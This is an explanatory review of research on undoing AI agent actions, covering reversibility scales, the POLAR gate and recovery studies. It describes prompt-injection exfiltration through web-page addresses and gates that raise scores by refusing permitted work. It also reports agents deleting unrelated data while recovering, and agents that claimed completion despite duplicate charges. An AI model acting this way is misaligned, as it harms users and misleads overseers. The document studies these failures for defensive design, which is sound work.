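A hint about compensation might not pass the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's test for new hints. In its March post, the project argues that hints should remain useful even if some servers get them wrong, and that anything that is useful only if true should be enforced elsewhere. A promise that the customer can cancel for $99 is of little use if it is false. The project also suggests that developers try new ideas in a separate field for custom data. That field could hold a reversibility class, although ordinary MCP software would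 ignore it.

### Undoing a mistake without losing later work

An undo should remove the agent's mistake and keep any legitimate changes people have made since. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an edit to a private file, using four versions of the file each time.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has changed it | Merge the versions |
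|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

All four versions gave the same results. Merging did best, because it could separate the two edits when they were in different paragraphs. When both edits were on one line, no method could remove the agent's change and keep the colleague's, and the two careful methods left the conflict for a person to resolve. Waghmare and Sufi always made the edits one after another, so the tests don't cover a colleague who is typing while the undo runs.

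In one database test, an agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its state before the agent acted, but also deleted the other person's row. Comparing the result only with the original state isn't a good enough check, because it would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

Changing back only what the agent changed worked better. In another test, the agent overwrote a value in a database. The undo restored the old value if the agent's value was still there, and did nothing if someone had since changed that row. It kept later changes to other rows. The registry puts this tool in R4 because its changes are already committed when the call returns, so the database's own rollback command can't reverse them. The undo was possible only because Waghmare and Sufi had saved the old value first.

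They also found an exception to one of their own R1 labels. Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, stores changes in batches called commits. The registry classifies making a commit as R1 because a command called soft reset can undo it. This worked in ordinary cases, but if the agent made the commit in the middle of merging two lines of work, the reset restored the files and lost the markers that record the unfinished merge. Git would then no longer treat the merge as in progress, though a programmer who looked only at the files would see nothing wrong.

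The same command can also undo the wrong commit. When a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, going back one step removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's mistaken commit in place. The colleague's file was still on disk, so the work wasn't lost. Checking that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this.

Waghmare and Sufi consider the failed merge a useful result because it shows that a registry entry can be specific enough to be proved wrong. They conclude that having an undo command doesn't justify letting an agent act alone. The owner also needs to know when the command works and what else it changes.

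### A closed tab in three browsers

Closing a browser tab can destroy a half-written message. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into several test pages, closed the tabs and then used each browser's command for reopening them.

| Type of page | Chromium 158 | Firefox 160 | Safari 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Full draft | Full draft | Empty |
| Plain text box, every change saved | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
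| Plain text box, only the first edit saved | Full draft | Full draft | First edit only |
| Editor for formatted text, nothing saved | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Whether an unsaved draft survived depended as much on how the user returned to the page as on the browser. The draft was lost in all three browsers if the user opened the page's address again instead of reopening the tab. It was also lost after a restart in Chromium and Firefox; Waghmare and Sufi didn't test restarts in Safari. The undo window for an unsaved draft in Chromium and Firefox therefore ends when the browser restarts, if not before.

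The registry puts closing a tab in R3. That seems too cautious for the page that saved every change, because the full draft came back in all three browsers. It may be too lenient for the formatted-text editor, where nothing the testers tried brought the draft back. An agent that knows only that it is about to close a tab can't tell which case applies.

The difference between browsers may partly reflect how Waghmare and Sufi ran the tests. They controlled Chromium and Firefox through automation software without a visible window, but used Safari's ordinary menus on a desktop.

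### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also tested how often the scale would interrupt an agent and whether it would catch attacks, using 2,158 recorded runs from two public test sets, AgentDojo and τ²-bench. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model.

In 949 runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent would read, such as a message or a web page. The other 1,209 runs were benign, with no attack. The attack succeeded in 47 of the 949 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action that carried it out in 29 of those.

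The paper's method for the replay, called the session guard, adds a rule to the basic scale. Once an agent has read any data, a call that could send data out becomes R4 unless every destination is on an approved list. The table compares the session guard with simpler rules.

| Rule | Attack actions held for approval, out of 29 | Approval requests in benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
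| Ask about writing but not reading | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Treat web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |
| Treat every web visit as R4 | 29 | 1,911 |

The session guard caught 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule and made only nine more approval requests in benign runs. It caught all 11 because it treats a web visit as a possible leak. To open a web page, the agent has to send the page's address to whoever runs the site, and the address can contain private data. An attacker could, for example, tell the agent to open a page on the attacker's site with a customer's password at the end of the address. A rule that lets agents read freely would allow this, because opening a page looks like reading.

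When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, the number caught fell back to 18. When they put every web visit in R4, they caught all 29 with just seven more requests than the session guard. The replay is good evidence for being careful about web visits, but gives little reason to prefer five classes to two. Calls in R2, R3 and R4 all triggered a request, so the differences between those classes had no effect on the result. Waghmare and Sufi describe the 29 out of 29 as a result of this particular setup, not a general rate of preventing attacks.

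The nine extra requests are also a net figure. Benign requests rose from 34 to 47 in tasks that used the chat program Slack, where all 11 extra attack actions occurred. They fell by four in office tasks such as handling email and stayed the same elsewhere. A company whose agents mostly work in Slack could see a much larger increase than the overall 0.5%.

Both rules would interrupt people often. Of the 770 benign runs in which the agent completed its task, 651 would have had at least one approval request under the session guard, and 652 under the read/write rule. Waghmare and Sufi considered whether the guard might reduce the number of requests, and report that it didn't.

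Backups hardly helped. The agents added text to a file 59 times, and a private backup could have made the change restorable in 15 of those cases. Those backups would have removed 14 requests from the runs with attacks but only one from the benign runs. Backups might remove more requests for an agent that mostly edits files.

Also, holding an action for approval stops it only if the person says no. The Citibank employee who released the Revlon payment saw a warning and clicked "YES". The replay used old recordings, so it can't show how people would have answered or what the agents would have done next.

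### Disagreement about the middle classes

Sufi, one of the two people behind the scale, reviewed 150 of the registry's labels with help from AI. He gave reasons for the first nine ratings himself and approved the AI's suggestions in batches for the other 139. He left two tools unrated for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 of the 148 tools he rated.

| Registry class | Tools rated | Same class | Less reversible | More reversible |
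|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The ratings agreed on 58 of 68 tools at the two ends of the scale, but on only 17 of 80 in the middle. This is a serious problem because only the middle classes capture degrees of reversibility. Under the registry's ratings, an agent could use any of the 31 R1 tools and notify someone afterwards, but under the review's ratings, it would have to ask first or have a budget for 30 of them.

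Waghmare and Sufi reply that the match rate neither measures the registry's accuracy nor proves the scale invalid. They attribute the differences partly to unstated assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change and who can carry out the recovery. Some of the AI's suggestions were also wrong. One rated a browser search tool R0 without accounting for an option that saves the results to a file.

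The sample also understates the overall match across the registry, because it included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools. Weighting each class by its size raises the match to roughly 74%, but doesn't make the middle classes any more reliable. And a coauthor approving an AI's suggestions isn't an independent check. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge this and call for several people to rate the tools separately, using the same evidence and an agreed definition of which effects count.

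Even if everyone agreed on the labels, R3 would cover very different mistakes. Suppose an agent locks a colleague out of a shared folder for a minute, deletes a table that the company's database administrator can restore in an hour, and sends $10,000 to the wrong company. Locking the folder is R3 because the scale puts changes to access in that class however briefly they last, much as the EU does not count certain harms as easily reversible. Deleting the table is R3 because restoring it takes another person. The payment is probably R3 too, since recovering it depends on a bank or the recipient.

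The suggested rule for all three is to ask every time. But restoring the table might cost $100 of the administrator's time, while the payment had an estimated expected loss of $2,500, mostly because the recipient might refuse. R3 puts slow recoveries, expensive recoveries and recoveries that somebody else can block in the same class. A company that wanted to let its agent delete tables without asking, but not send payments, would need to record those differences itself.

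Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 combines different things, and suggest adding the conditions for recovery to each record. Their records already have optional fields for compensation and undo windows. They haven't tested a revised scale or tried combining theirs with POLAR, which gives each call a numerical score.

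## POLAR: scoring an action by its weakest undo step

A numeric score can distinguish mistakes that a five-class scale groups together. POLAR, the system Kang and colleagues built for small AI agents, gives each tool call a score from 0 to 1 before the call runs. It looks for a sequence of tool calls that would undo the action, scores each step, and uses the lowest step score as the score for the call. If it finds no sequence, or the score is below 0.80, it blocks the call and replaces the agent's message with a standard refusal.

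POLAR makes this decision without calling an AI model. A person, whom Kang and colleagues call the curator, writes down in advance what each tool changes and which tools can undo that change. At every turn, the program rebuilds a record of the current state from the database and the agent's past calls.

### Five relations between an action and its undo

The curator uses one or more of five relations to describe each tool that changes something. In the table, w is the curator's confidence that the entry is right.

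| Relation | Meaning | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | Another tool puts the old value back | None among the airline tools | w |
| Bounded reversal | The tool can undo its own change while some condition holds | Changing the bags on a reservation | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | A further call undoes the change but leaves a named loss | Changing flights and paying the price difference | w × (1 − loss) |
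| Irreversible consumption | The tool uses something up | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
| External side effect | Something leaves the system | Emailing a certificate to a customer | 0 |

The airline tools have no exact inverses because a passenger who cancels and rebooks gets a new reservation number. None of the relations describes a recovery that depends on someone else's agreement, so POLAR has no direct equivalent of R3 on the five-class scale or of p in the expected-loss formula.

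If an agent proposes to book a flight and then add two bags, POLAR works backwards from the latest call, so its undo sequence removes the bags and then cancels the booking. If there are several ways to undo a call, POLAR tries every combination, discards those with a step that scores below 0.80, and picks the remaining sequence with the lowest total loss. It uses the total only to choose among these remaining sequences, so a large total never blocks an action.

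The undo sequence is plausible but untested. In the experiments, POLAR also checked its conditions against the state before the action, without simulating the full state afterwards, so an undo that is available before the action could become unavailable once the action has run.

### Weights set by hand

The curator chooses both the confidence weight and the loss weight. Suppose the curator is 95% confident that cancelling will undo a booking and puts the loss at 10%. The score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the booking passes. If the loss is 25%, the score is 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.71, and POLAR blocks the booking. At this level of confidence, a booking passes only if the loss is no more than about 16%.

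A confidence of 0.90 with a loss of 5% also gives 0.855. But the two cases call for different responses, because the principal can test an undo that the curator doubts, but testing won't reduce a known fee.

The loss is a share of the value, so the score ignores how much money is at stake. A $99 fee is 33% of a $300 ticket and about 10% of a $1,000 ticket. With 95% confidence, the cheap ticket would score 0.64 and fail, while the expensive one would score 0.86 and pass, although the fee is the same and the principal has more to lose if the cancellation goes wrong. In practice, POLAR wouldn't distinguish between the two tickets, because the curator sets one loss weight for a whole class of losses, such as cancellation fees.

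An omission can be worse than a poor estimate. If the curator records that an agent can delete a posted message but forgets that people may already have read it, POLAR could approve the post. An AI model can draft entries for new tools, but POLAR doesn't use the drafts until the curator approves them.

### When the weakest step is the right measure

An action with three undo steps that each score 0.85 passes, because POLAR uses the lowest score. Multiplying the scores would give 0.61, which would fail. The right method depends on what the scores mean.

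If each score is the chance that a step works, and recovery needs all three steps, the result depends on how the failures are related:

| How the steps fail | Chance that all three work |
|---|---|
| All together, for example because they share one booking system | 0.85 |
| Independently, for example at three unrelated suppliers | 0.61 |
| Never more than one at a time | 0.55 |

A principal who doesn't know how the failures are related can only place the chance between 0.55 and 0.85. The weakest-step rule always takes the top of that range, which is the most optimistic estimate possible.

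Scoring by the weakest step works better for losses. If an agent cancels three $100 bookings, each with a 15% fee, the principal gets back $255 of $300, or 85%, which matches the score of 0.85. Multiplying the step scores would be right if one refund passed through three intermediaries and each kept 15% of what it received. But the weakest-step rule can be much too strict. If undoing an action loses 1% of a $1,000 flight and half of a $10 seat reservation, the principal loses only $15 out of $1,010, yet the score is 0.50 and POLAR blocks the action.

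One advantage of the rule is that POLAR can identify the step that caused a refusal, so a person can check that entry. The rule also doesn't penalise long sequences of harmless steps. If POLAR multiplied the step scores instead, 23 steps scored at 0.99 each would give an overall score below 0.80. Discounted reachability does multiply, so a longer way back always scores lower. Since POLAR's scores mix confidence with loss, no single way of combining the scores is right for both. It would probably be better to keep the two separate, add the losses in dollars, and multiply the confidence weights unless the steps are likely to fail together.

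### Six agents on customer-service tasks

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark in which an agent works as a customer-service representative and another AI model plays the customer. The agent has written rules to follow, and tools for reading and changing a company's database. The airline and retail tasks mostly reward the agent for leaving the database in the correct final state and telling the customer any required facts.

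Kang and colleagues tested six models in the airline, retail and telecom domains. Each combination of model and domain had 150 attempted runs with POLAR and 150 without, three for each of 50 tasks. The table shows the mean reward without POLAR, then with it.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.06 |
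| Nemotron 9B | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.37 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.09 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.27 |

Reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models and fell for the two stronger ones. On retail tasks, it fell for five of the six models, by as much as 0.24.

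Technical errors such as timeouts ended some runs early, including 84 of the 150 Gemini retail runs with POLAR. Kang and colleagues therefore made a second comparison using only matching runs in which neither version had such an error. Three of the four airline gains largely remained, but Gemini's shrank to 0.07, which is within the margin of error. The large retail losses barely changed.

### Gains from refusing

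Many of the airline customers ask for something the rules forbid, so an agent can pass those tasks by changing nothing. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) counts 24 such tasks out of 50, or 20 in an older version of the benchmark. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that on the benchmark's predecessor, τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

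An agent that refused every change would therefore score around 0.4 or 0.5 on airline tasks. The six models scored between 0.28 and 0.66 without POLAR, and between 0.39 and 0.54 with it. More refusals alone would narrow the range like this, by raising the weak agents' scores and lowering the strong ones'.

Kang and colleagues also tested versions of POLAR with some relations switched off, using Qwen3-8B on airline tasks. One version accepted only exact inverses, which the airline tools lack, so it blocked nearly every change. It still raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Each version had its own comparison runs, and the margins of error overlap, so this doesn't show that blocking nearly every change is better. But Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that searching for an undo sequence raises the reward any more than cautious refusal does.

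That makes POLAR's main sensitivity test less reassuring. The test covered 58 combinations of loss weights with Qwen3-8B, and mean reward never moved by more than 0.053. But if most of the gain comes from refusing, reward would change little even if the weights were badly wrong.

They also checked how many actions would pass at other thresholds, using 996 logged decisions where POLAR had found at least one possible undo sequence.

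| Domain | Pass at 0.50 | Pass at 0.70 | Pass at 0.80 | Pass at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100% | 37% | 37% | 18% |
| Retail | 100% | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Telecom | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

Nearly two-thirds of the airline decisions had a best score of at least 0.50 but below 0.70. A curator who judged the losses more leniently could have let many of them through. The test reused recorded runs, so it doesn't show what reward the agents would have earned at other thresholds.

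The scores are also coarser than a scale from 0 to 1 suggests. Across 979 approved sequences from other runs, POLAR gave only four different scores: 1.00, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. A threshold of 0.86 would have blocked about a third of the sequences.

### What POLAR blocked

POLAR blocked 1,745 decisions across the six models. In 910 of them it found no complete undo sequence, and in 833 it found an external side effect. In the other two, it stopped searching because the search had gone too deep.

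On airline tasks, POLAR mostly blocked flight changes and cancellations. An agent would undo a mistaken booking by cancelling it, but the cancellation has to pass the gate too. POLAR could therefore approve a booking because the agent can cancel it, then block the cancellation because the agent can't undo that.

On retail tasks, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and order cancellations, all because of external side effects. GPT-OSS-120B alone accounted for 150 blocked returns and 103 blocked exchanges. For returns and exchanges, the side effect is probably an email. Under the retail rules that Barres and colleagues reproduce, the customer receives one explaining how to send the items back. Nobody can unsend that email, but it does no harm and the customer needs it. Waghmare and Sufi would disregard it as an incidental notification.

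The same rules require the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. If the agent does this and POLAR then blocks a return, POLAR is refusing an instruction the customer has just confirmed. POLAR has another mode that asks for consent instead of refusing, which seems better suited to retail. Kang and colleagues don't report that mode's effect on reward because their archived results conflict with an earlier table.

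### Reward, harm and missed actions

A higher reward doesn't mean an agent did less harm. The benchmark gives no extra penalty for a serious mistake, so cancelling the wrong holiday and failing to update an address can both score zero. An agent can also break the rules and still get full reward. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports three retail runs in which the agent changed an order's address after changing its items. The rules forbid this sequence, but all three runs got full reward because the final database was correct.

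Even the rules are open to dispute. *Soteria* (2026) describes an airline run in which an agent upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it and got full reward. *Soteria* treats the upgrade as a violation, but Zhang and colleagues report that the reference solution in their version of the benchmark makes the same upgrade.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, separates harmful actions from missed ones by asking whether a task called for a change and whether the agent made one:

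| | Agent changes the database | Agent changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Task calls for a change | Correct action, though the details may be wrong | Missed action |
| Task calls for no change | Premature commitment | Correct refusal |

When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini ran without gates, Im found premature commitments in 19.3% of airline runs but only 0.8% of retail runs. A gate on retail tasks would therefore prevent few forbidden changes and could block many legitimate ones.

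Im also tested gates that used an AI model to check each change, and found no significant reduction in premature commitments. In one retail run, a customer legitimately asked to modify an order. The checker received only the first 800 characters of each message, but the order's status came at character 950. The checker rejected the change five times, and the gate then ended the conversation.

A missed action can also be hard to reverse. If a passenger asks to cancel a $300 flight within the 24-hour free cancellation window, and a gate blocks the request until the window closes, the passenger loses the right to a full refund. Because the airline's database hasn't changed, a gate that scores only the agent's changes would record no loss.

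Researchers can measure how much harm a gate prevents and how many legitimate actions it blocks separately from reward. Zhang and colleagues built a gate from the airline's written rules, without considering reversibility. It raised one agent's pass rate from 0.39 to 0.54 and cut the share of runs with a wrongful change from 54% to 35%. It blocked none of the 49 changes in the reference solutions. The gate made no clear difference to another agent, which mostly made permitted changes with the wrong details.

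*NOMOS* (2026) reports "safe completion", the share of runs that pass the benchmark without breaking a rule. It also checks whether a gate reduces violations only because the agent does less. In one comparison, violations fell from 188 to 40 over 456 runs, but activity did not fall proportionately.

Kang and colleagues didn't label the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or legitimate, so they can't say how often POLAR was right to refuse. A direct test would compare POLAR with a gate that blocks the same number of calls at random. If POLAR stopped more harmful calls and fewer legitimate ones, that would show its score helps distinguish the two.

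## Changing course mid-task: what agents spend on undoing their own work

Before an action, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it, but never runs that sequence. An agent actually has to undo its work if, for example, it has booked a hotel in the city centre and the user then asks for one near the airport. Most agents treat a request as fixed once work starts, so a user who changes their mind can either wait for the wrong result or stop the agent and lose its progress. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai and colleagues instead let the user send changes while the agent works, and examine what it takes to make each change.

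They put every action into one of four classes.

| Class | Meaning | Travel example |
|---|---|---|
| I (idempotent) | Changes nothing outside the agent | Searching for flights |
| R (reversible) | A second action cancels it exactly | Drafting an itinerary |
| K (compensable) | A further action reaches an acceptable state | Booking a hotel |
| X (irreversible) | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Making the final payment |

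"Idempotent" has a narrower meaning here than in MCP's hints. Moving a meeting to 3 p.m. twice has the same effect as moving it once, so the action is idempotent by MCP's definition. It isn't in class I, though, because it changes the calendar.

A task's *reversibility ratio* is the share of its available tools that are in class I or R. If nine of 12 tools are in these classes, the ratio is 0.75. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of n steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ratio) × n actions with unavoidable costs, or three in a 12-step run at that ratio. But the ratio doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool, and an agent could spend all 12 steps searching.

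The *adaptation cost* of a change is the cost of compensating for earlier actions plus the cost of the work the agent abandons.

### Rolling back to the earliest conflict

When the request changes, Zhai and colleagues' method checks the agent's steps in order and stops at the first K or X action that an AI model judges to conflict with the new request. The agent keeps everything before that action, undoes the action and everything after it, and plans again from there.

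Suppose a travel agent has taken these 11 steps when the user asks for a hotel near the airport. The prices are invented, except for the $99 flight fee.

| Step | Action | Class | Fee for undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Search for flights, hotels and visa rules | I | None |
| 6–8 | Draft an itinerary, packing list and expense report | R | None |
| 9 | Book a hotel in the city centre | K | $20 |
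| 10 | Book a flight | K | $99 |
| 11 | Add the trip to a calendar | R | None |

The earliest conflict is the hotel booking at step 9. If each abandoned step represents $5 of work, the possible responses cost:

| Response | Compensation | Abandoned work | Adaptation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo everything and start again | $119 | 11 steps, $55 | $174 |
| Roll back to the earliest conflict | $119 | 3 steps, $15 | $134 |
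| Undo only the hotel and the calendar entry | $20 | 2 steps, $10 | $30 |

The rule saves $40 compared with starting again, but it cancels a flight the traveller still wants. If the agent had booked the flight before the hotel, the rule would have kept the flight and cost only $30. Zhai and colleagues prove that their rule minimises adaptation cost, but the proof only compares different points at which to cut off the run, so it doesn't cover keeping a good step that comes after a bad one.

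In *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, Chowdhury (2026) tests that missing option by deciding separately whether to keep, patch or discard each earlier result. On 1,080 simulated travel-planning cases, this cut the average cost by 43% compared with a restart. When GPT-4o judged each result on its own, the method achieved only 44% of the possible savings. When the model only identified the type of change the user had made, and ordinary software traced which results depended on it, the method achieved 90%, even with the requests reworded to be less explicit. However, the method doesn't cover actions with outside effects that discarding a result can't undo, such as the flight booking.

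Undoing selected steps also requires a good record of which steps depend on which. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that proposes meeting times from an out-of-date calendar and then sends invitations. The software can rerun the first part, but the invitations may then refer to a time no longer among the proposed times. DART therefore does not roll back one part of a task if finished later work has already used its output.

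### StreamBench

Zhai and colleagues tested their rule on StreamBench, a set of three simulated office tasks of 12 to 15 steps each: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. They varied the reversibility ratio from 1.0 to 0.25 by changing which tools the agent had. The 1,008 main runs, 144 for each of seven methods, used DeepSeek-V3, now an old model. Another AI model scored the results from 1 to 5. The table shows five of the methods.

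| Method | Quality | Wasted steps | Undo calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know about the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Start again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 | 116,600 |
| Roll back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Carry on with the new request, undoing nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 0 | 110,000 |

The rule produced results statistically indistinguishable in quality from a full restart's, and it wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. But it used 17% more tokens, the units of text by which developers usually pay for a model, so it wasn't cheaper to run.

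Much of the 14.6 comes from the benchmark's timing. The change always arrives just after the agent's first K or X action and contradicts that action. The earliest conflicting step is therefore also the most recent one, so the rule undoes one step, while a restart also discards the eight harmless steps before it. Zhai and colleagues also tested later changes, using a script in place of the model. When the change came after all the K and X actions, the rule wasted 2.10 steps and a restart wasted 7.67, less than four times as many.

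The results by ratio are less tidy than the theory suggests.

| Measure | Ratio 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality: know from the start | 3.89 | 3.83 | 3.52 | 3.36 |
| Quality: start again | 3.93 | 3.07 | 2.80 | 2.67 |
| Quality: earliest conflict | 3.70 | 3.06 | 2.84 | 2.92 |
| Quality: carry on, undoing nothing | 3.70 | 2.78 | 2.96 | 2.92 |
| Steps wasted by starting again | 4.0 | 10.1 | 15.1 | 12.1 |

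Every method in the table did best when all the tools were harmless or reversible. When the ratio of such tools was lower, it predicted little about how well the rule performed. The rule fell short of an agent that knew from the start by 0.77 at a ratio of 0.75, but by only 0.44 at 0.25, where adapting should have been hardest.

Undoing the conflicting action didn't clearly help either. Carrying on without undoing anything did just as well at 1.00 and 0.25, better at 0.50, and worse only at 0.75. (Its overall score of 2.78 equals its lowest score in this table, so it can't be the average of all four columns, and the two tables apparently cover different runs.) In a smaller set of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule scored 2.07, a full restart 2.48 and ignoring the user 2.08. Zhai and colleagues plausibly attribute such results to weaker models' difficulty in planning again after an undo.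 A stronger model might do better, but they didn't test one.

### True by definition

The central proposition of *Revisable by Design* is that a conflicting K action always costs something to put right, and that a conflicting X action makes it impossible to satisfy the new request fully. Both parts are true by definition, because a K action has no exact inverse and a compensation that costs more than zero, and an X action has no acceptable compensation. StreamBench therefore can't confirm the proposition, since no experiment could refute it.

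A better model can't lower a cancellation fee that the principal already owes, but better tools or a better order of work can help avoid one. In the travel example, booking the flight before the hotel would have saved $104.

The proposition assumes that compensation works. StreamBench's tools are simulated, so no real hotel refuses a cancellation and no real airline changes its fee. Zhai and colleagues also leave time out of the model, on the grounds that time already spent can't be recovered, but undoing an action takes further time. If the agent spends a day emailing the hotel before it turns to the flight, the free 24-hour cancellation period may have expired.

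### When recovery adds harm

AppWorld is a set of simulated apps for shopping, payments, email and similar tasks. Agents control the apps by writing short programs. A program might add an item to a shopping cart, save an address and then crash before placing the order. The first two changes remain, but the agent sees only an error.

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined 13,988 recorded runs and found 1,897 programs that had failed after at least one call that changes data. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the program and made those calls again. Trofimov and Novikov replayed a random sample of 200 cases and compared the databases before the failure, just after it and at the end of the run. They confirmed a partial change in 145 cases, and in 143 of these they could tell whether the agent's later actions did harm.

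Agents did harm in 30 of the 143 recoveries after a partial change. Twenty repeated an action that had already happened. Four deleted data unrelated to the task, for example by emptying a shopping cart the user had filled before the run. Six made a new wrong change, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. None of the 30 had repaired the harm by the end of its run. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, Trofimov and Novikov estimate that 24.6% of such recoveries do harm, with an uncertainty range of 15.6% to 34.4%.

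A monitor that flagged repeated calls would have missed much of this. Across all the harmful cases in the sample, including those without a confirmed partial change, it caught 75% of the duplications but only 41% of the harm. It can't detect a first deletion or a first wrong order because there is no earlier call to match it with.

These figures don't show how often a listed undo goes wrong. Most of the agents were trying to finish the task, not reverse it, and some of the new mistakes might have happened without a crash. The evidence also comes mainly from one shopping app and older models, with only nine of the 200 sampled cases involving models from 2026. But the four deletions show that an agent can do damage while clearing up, which is a useful warning about compensation.

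### Why an error doesn't show that an action failed

In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that a timeout leaves three possibilities. The agent sees the same message in each case, but the right response differs.

| What happened to the request | If the agent tries again | If the agent runs the undo |
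|---|---|---|
| It failed | The task can succeed | There is nothing to undo |
| It succeeded, but the confirmation got lost | The action happens twice | The undo can work |
| It is still on its way | The action may happen twice | The undo may arrive too early |

An agent can also be unsure whether its attempt to undo an action worked. If a request to cancel a flight times out, the agent doesn't know whether the passenger still has a seat.

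Zhu and colleagues tested software that works out which possibilities fit the evidence and advises an agent on its next step. With this advice, two small models reached a provably safe finish in 30 of 58 simulated cases, compared with 9 when they had only the evidence. But in a separate test without AI models, simple rules such as "check, then wait" completed 28 of 37 cases, the same number as the planning software. The researchers also gave the software a full list of what each service might do, which a real company would rarely have.

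Recent models usually look up the record before trying again, but this check can miss a request that is still on its way. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on simulated services. The six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs when only the confirmation was lost, and in 56% when the first request was still on its way.

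Li proves that checking alone can't prevent duplicate bookings unless there is a known limit on how late a request can arrive. Suppose an agent always tries again if it finds no booking within ten minutes. If the first request arrives after 20 minutes, the agent has already made a second booking. An agent that never tries again avoids the duplicate but ends up with no booking if the first request failed.

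A better solution is an *idempotency key*, a label that the agent attaches to a request. If the agent sends the request again with the same key, the service doesn't repeat the action. When Li made keys available for every action that could create a duplicate, the duplication rate fell from 28% to 4%. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent their first request without a key.

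The key helps only if the agent reuses it when it repeats an action. In a pilot of 17 AppWorld cases, Trofimov and Novikov had a small model choose the keys for its own actions. They detected no reduction in harm, because the model kept inventing new keys for the same action. It is probably safer for the software around the agent to assign the key.

Li counts a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, since the customer was still charged twice. Few agents seemed aware of the duplicates. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

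### Robust Agent Compensation

RAC, the logging and recovery system from Perera and colleagues, retries a failed call only if the error looks temporary, and uses an AI model to find an alternative tool. If neither works, it compensates for everything the agent has done, including steps before the earliest conflict. If a car booking fails, for example, RAC also cancels a flight the traveller might have kept. It then reports these events to the agent.

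To specify which tool reverses which in RAC, a developer can list the pairs in the agent's settings, or the tool's maker can add them to a custom field in the tool's MCP description. If neither has done so, RAC uses an AI model to guess the pairs. Perera and colleagues used these guesses in most of their tests.

They compared RAC with an ordinary agent and with SagaLLM, which plans a whole task and its compensations in advance. The table shows results on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Kang and colleagues used for POLAR.

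| Domain | Ordinary agent: success | SagaLLM: success | RAC: success | RAC: task fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Retail | 90% | 98% | 100% | 89% |
| Telecom | 45% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

"Success" includes declining a task without leaving side effects, which is why RAC's completion rates are lower. RAC did about as well as SagaLLM here and was faster on airline and retail tasks.

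The best test of compensation is a task that Perera and colleagues call the "Grand Rollback". The agent has to book flights for three people, but the third booking always fails, so it must cancel the first two. The ordinary agent failed all three attempts. RAC, an agent with a purpose-built recovery system, succeeded in two of three attempts with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. Three attempts are too few to compare the models, but RAC still failed four of its six attempts at a task that needs only two cancellations.

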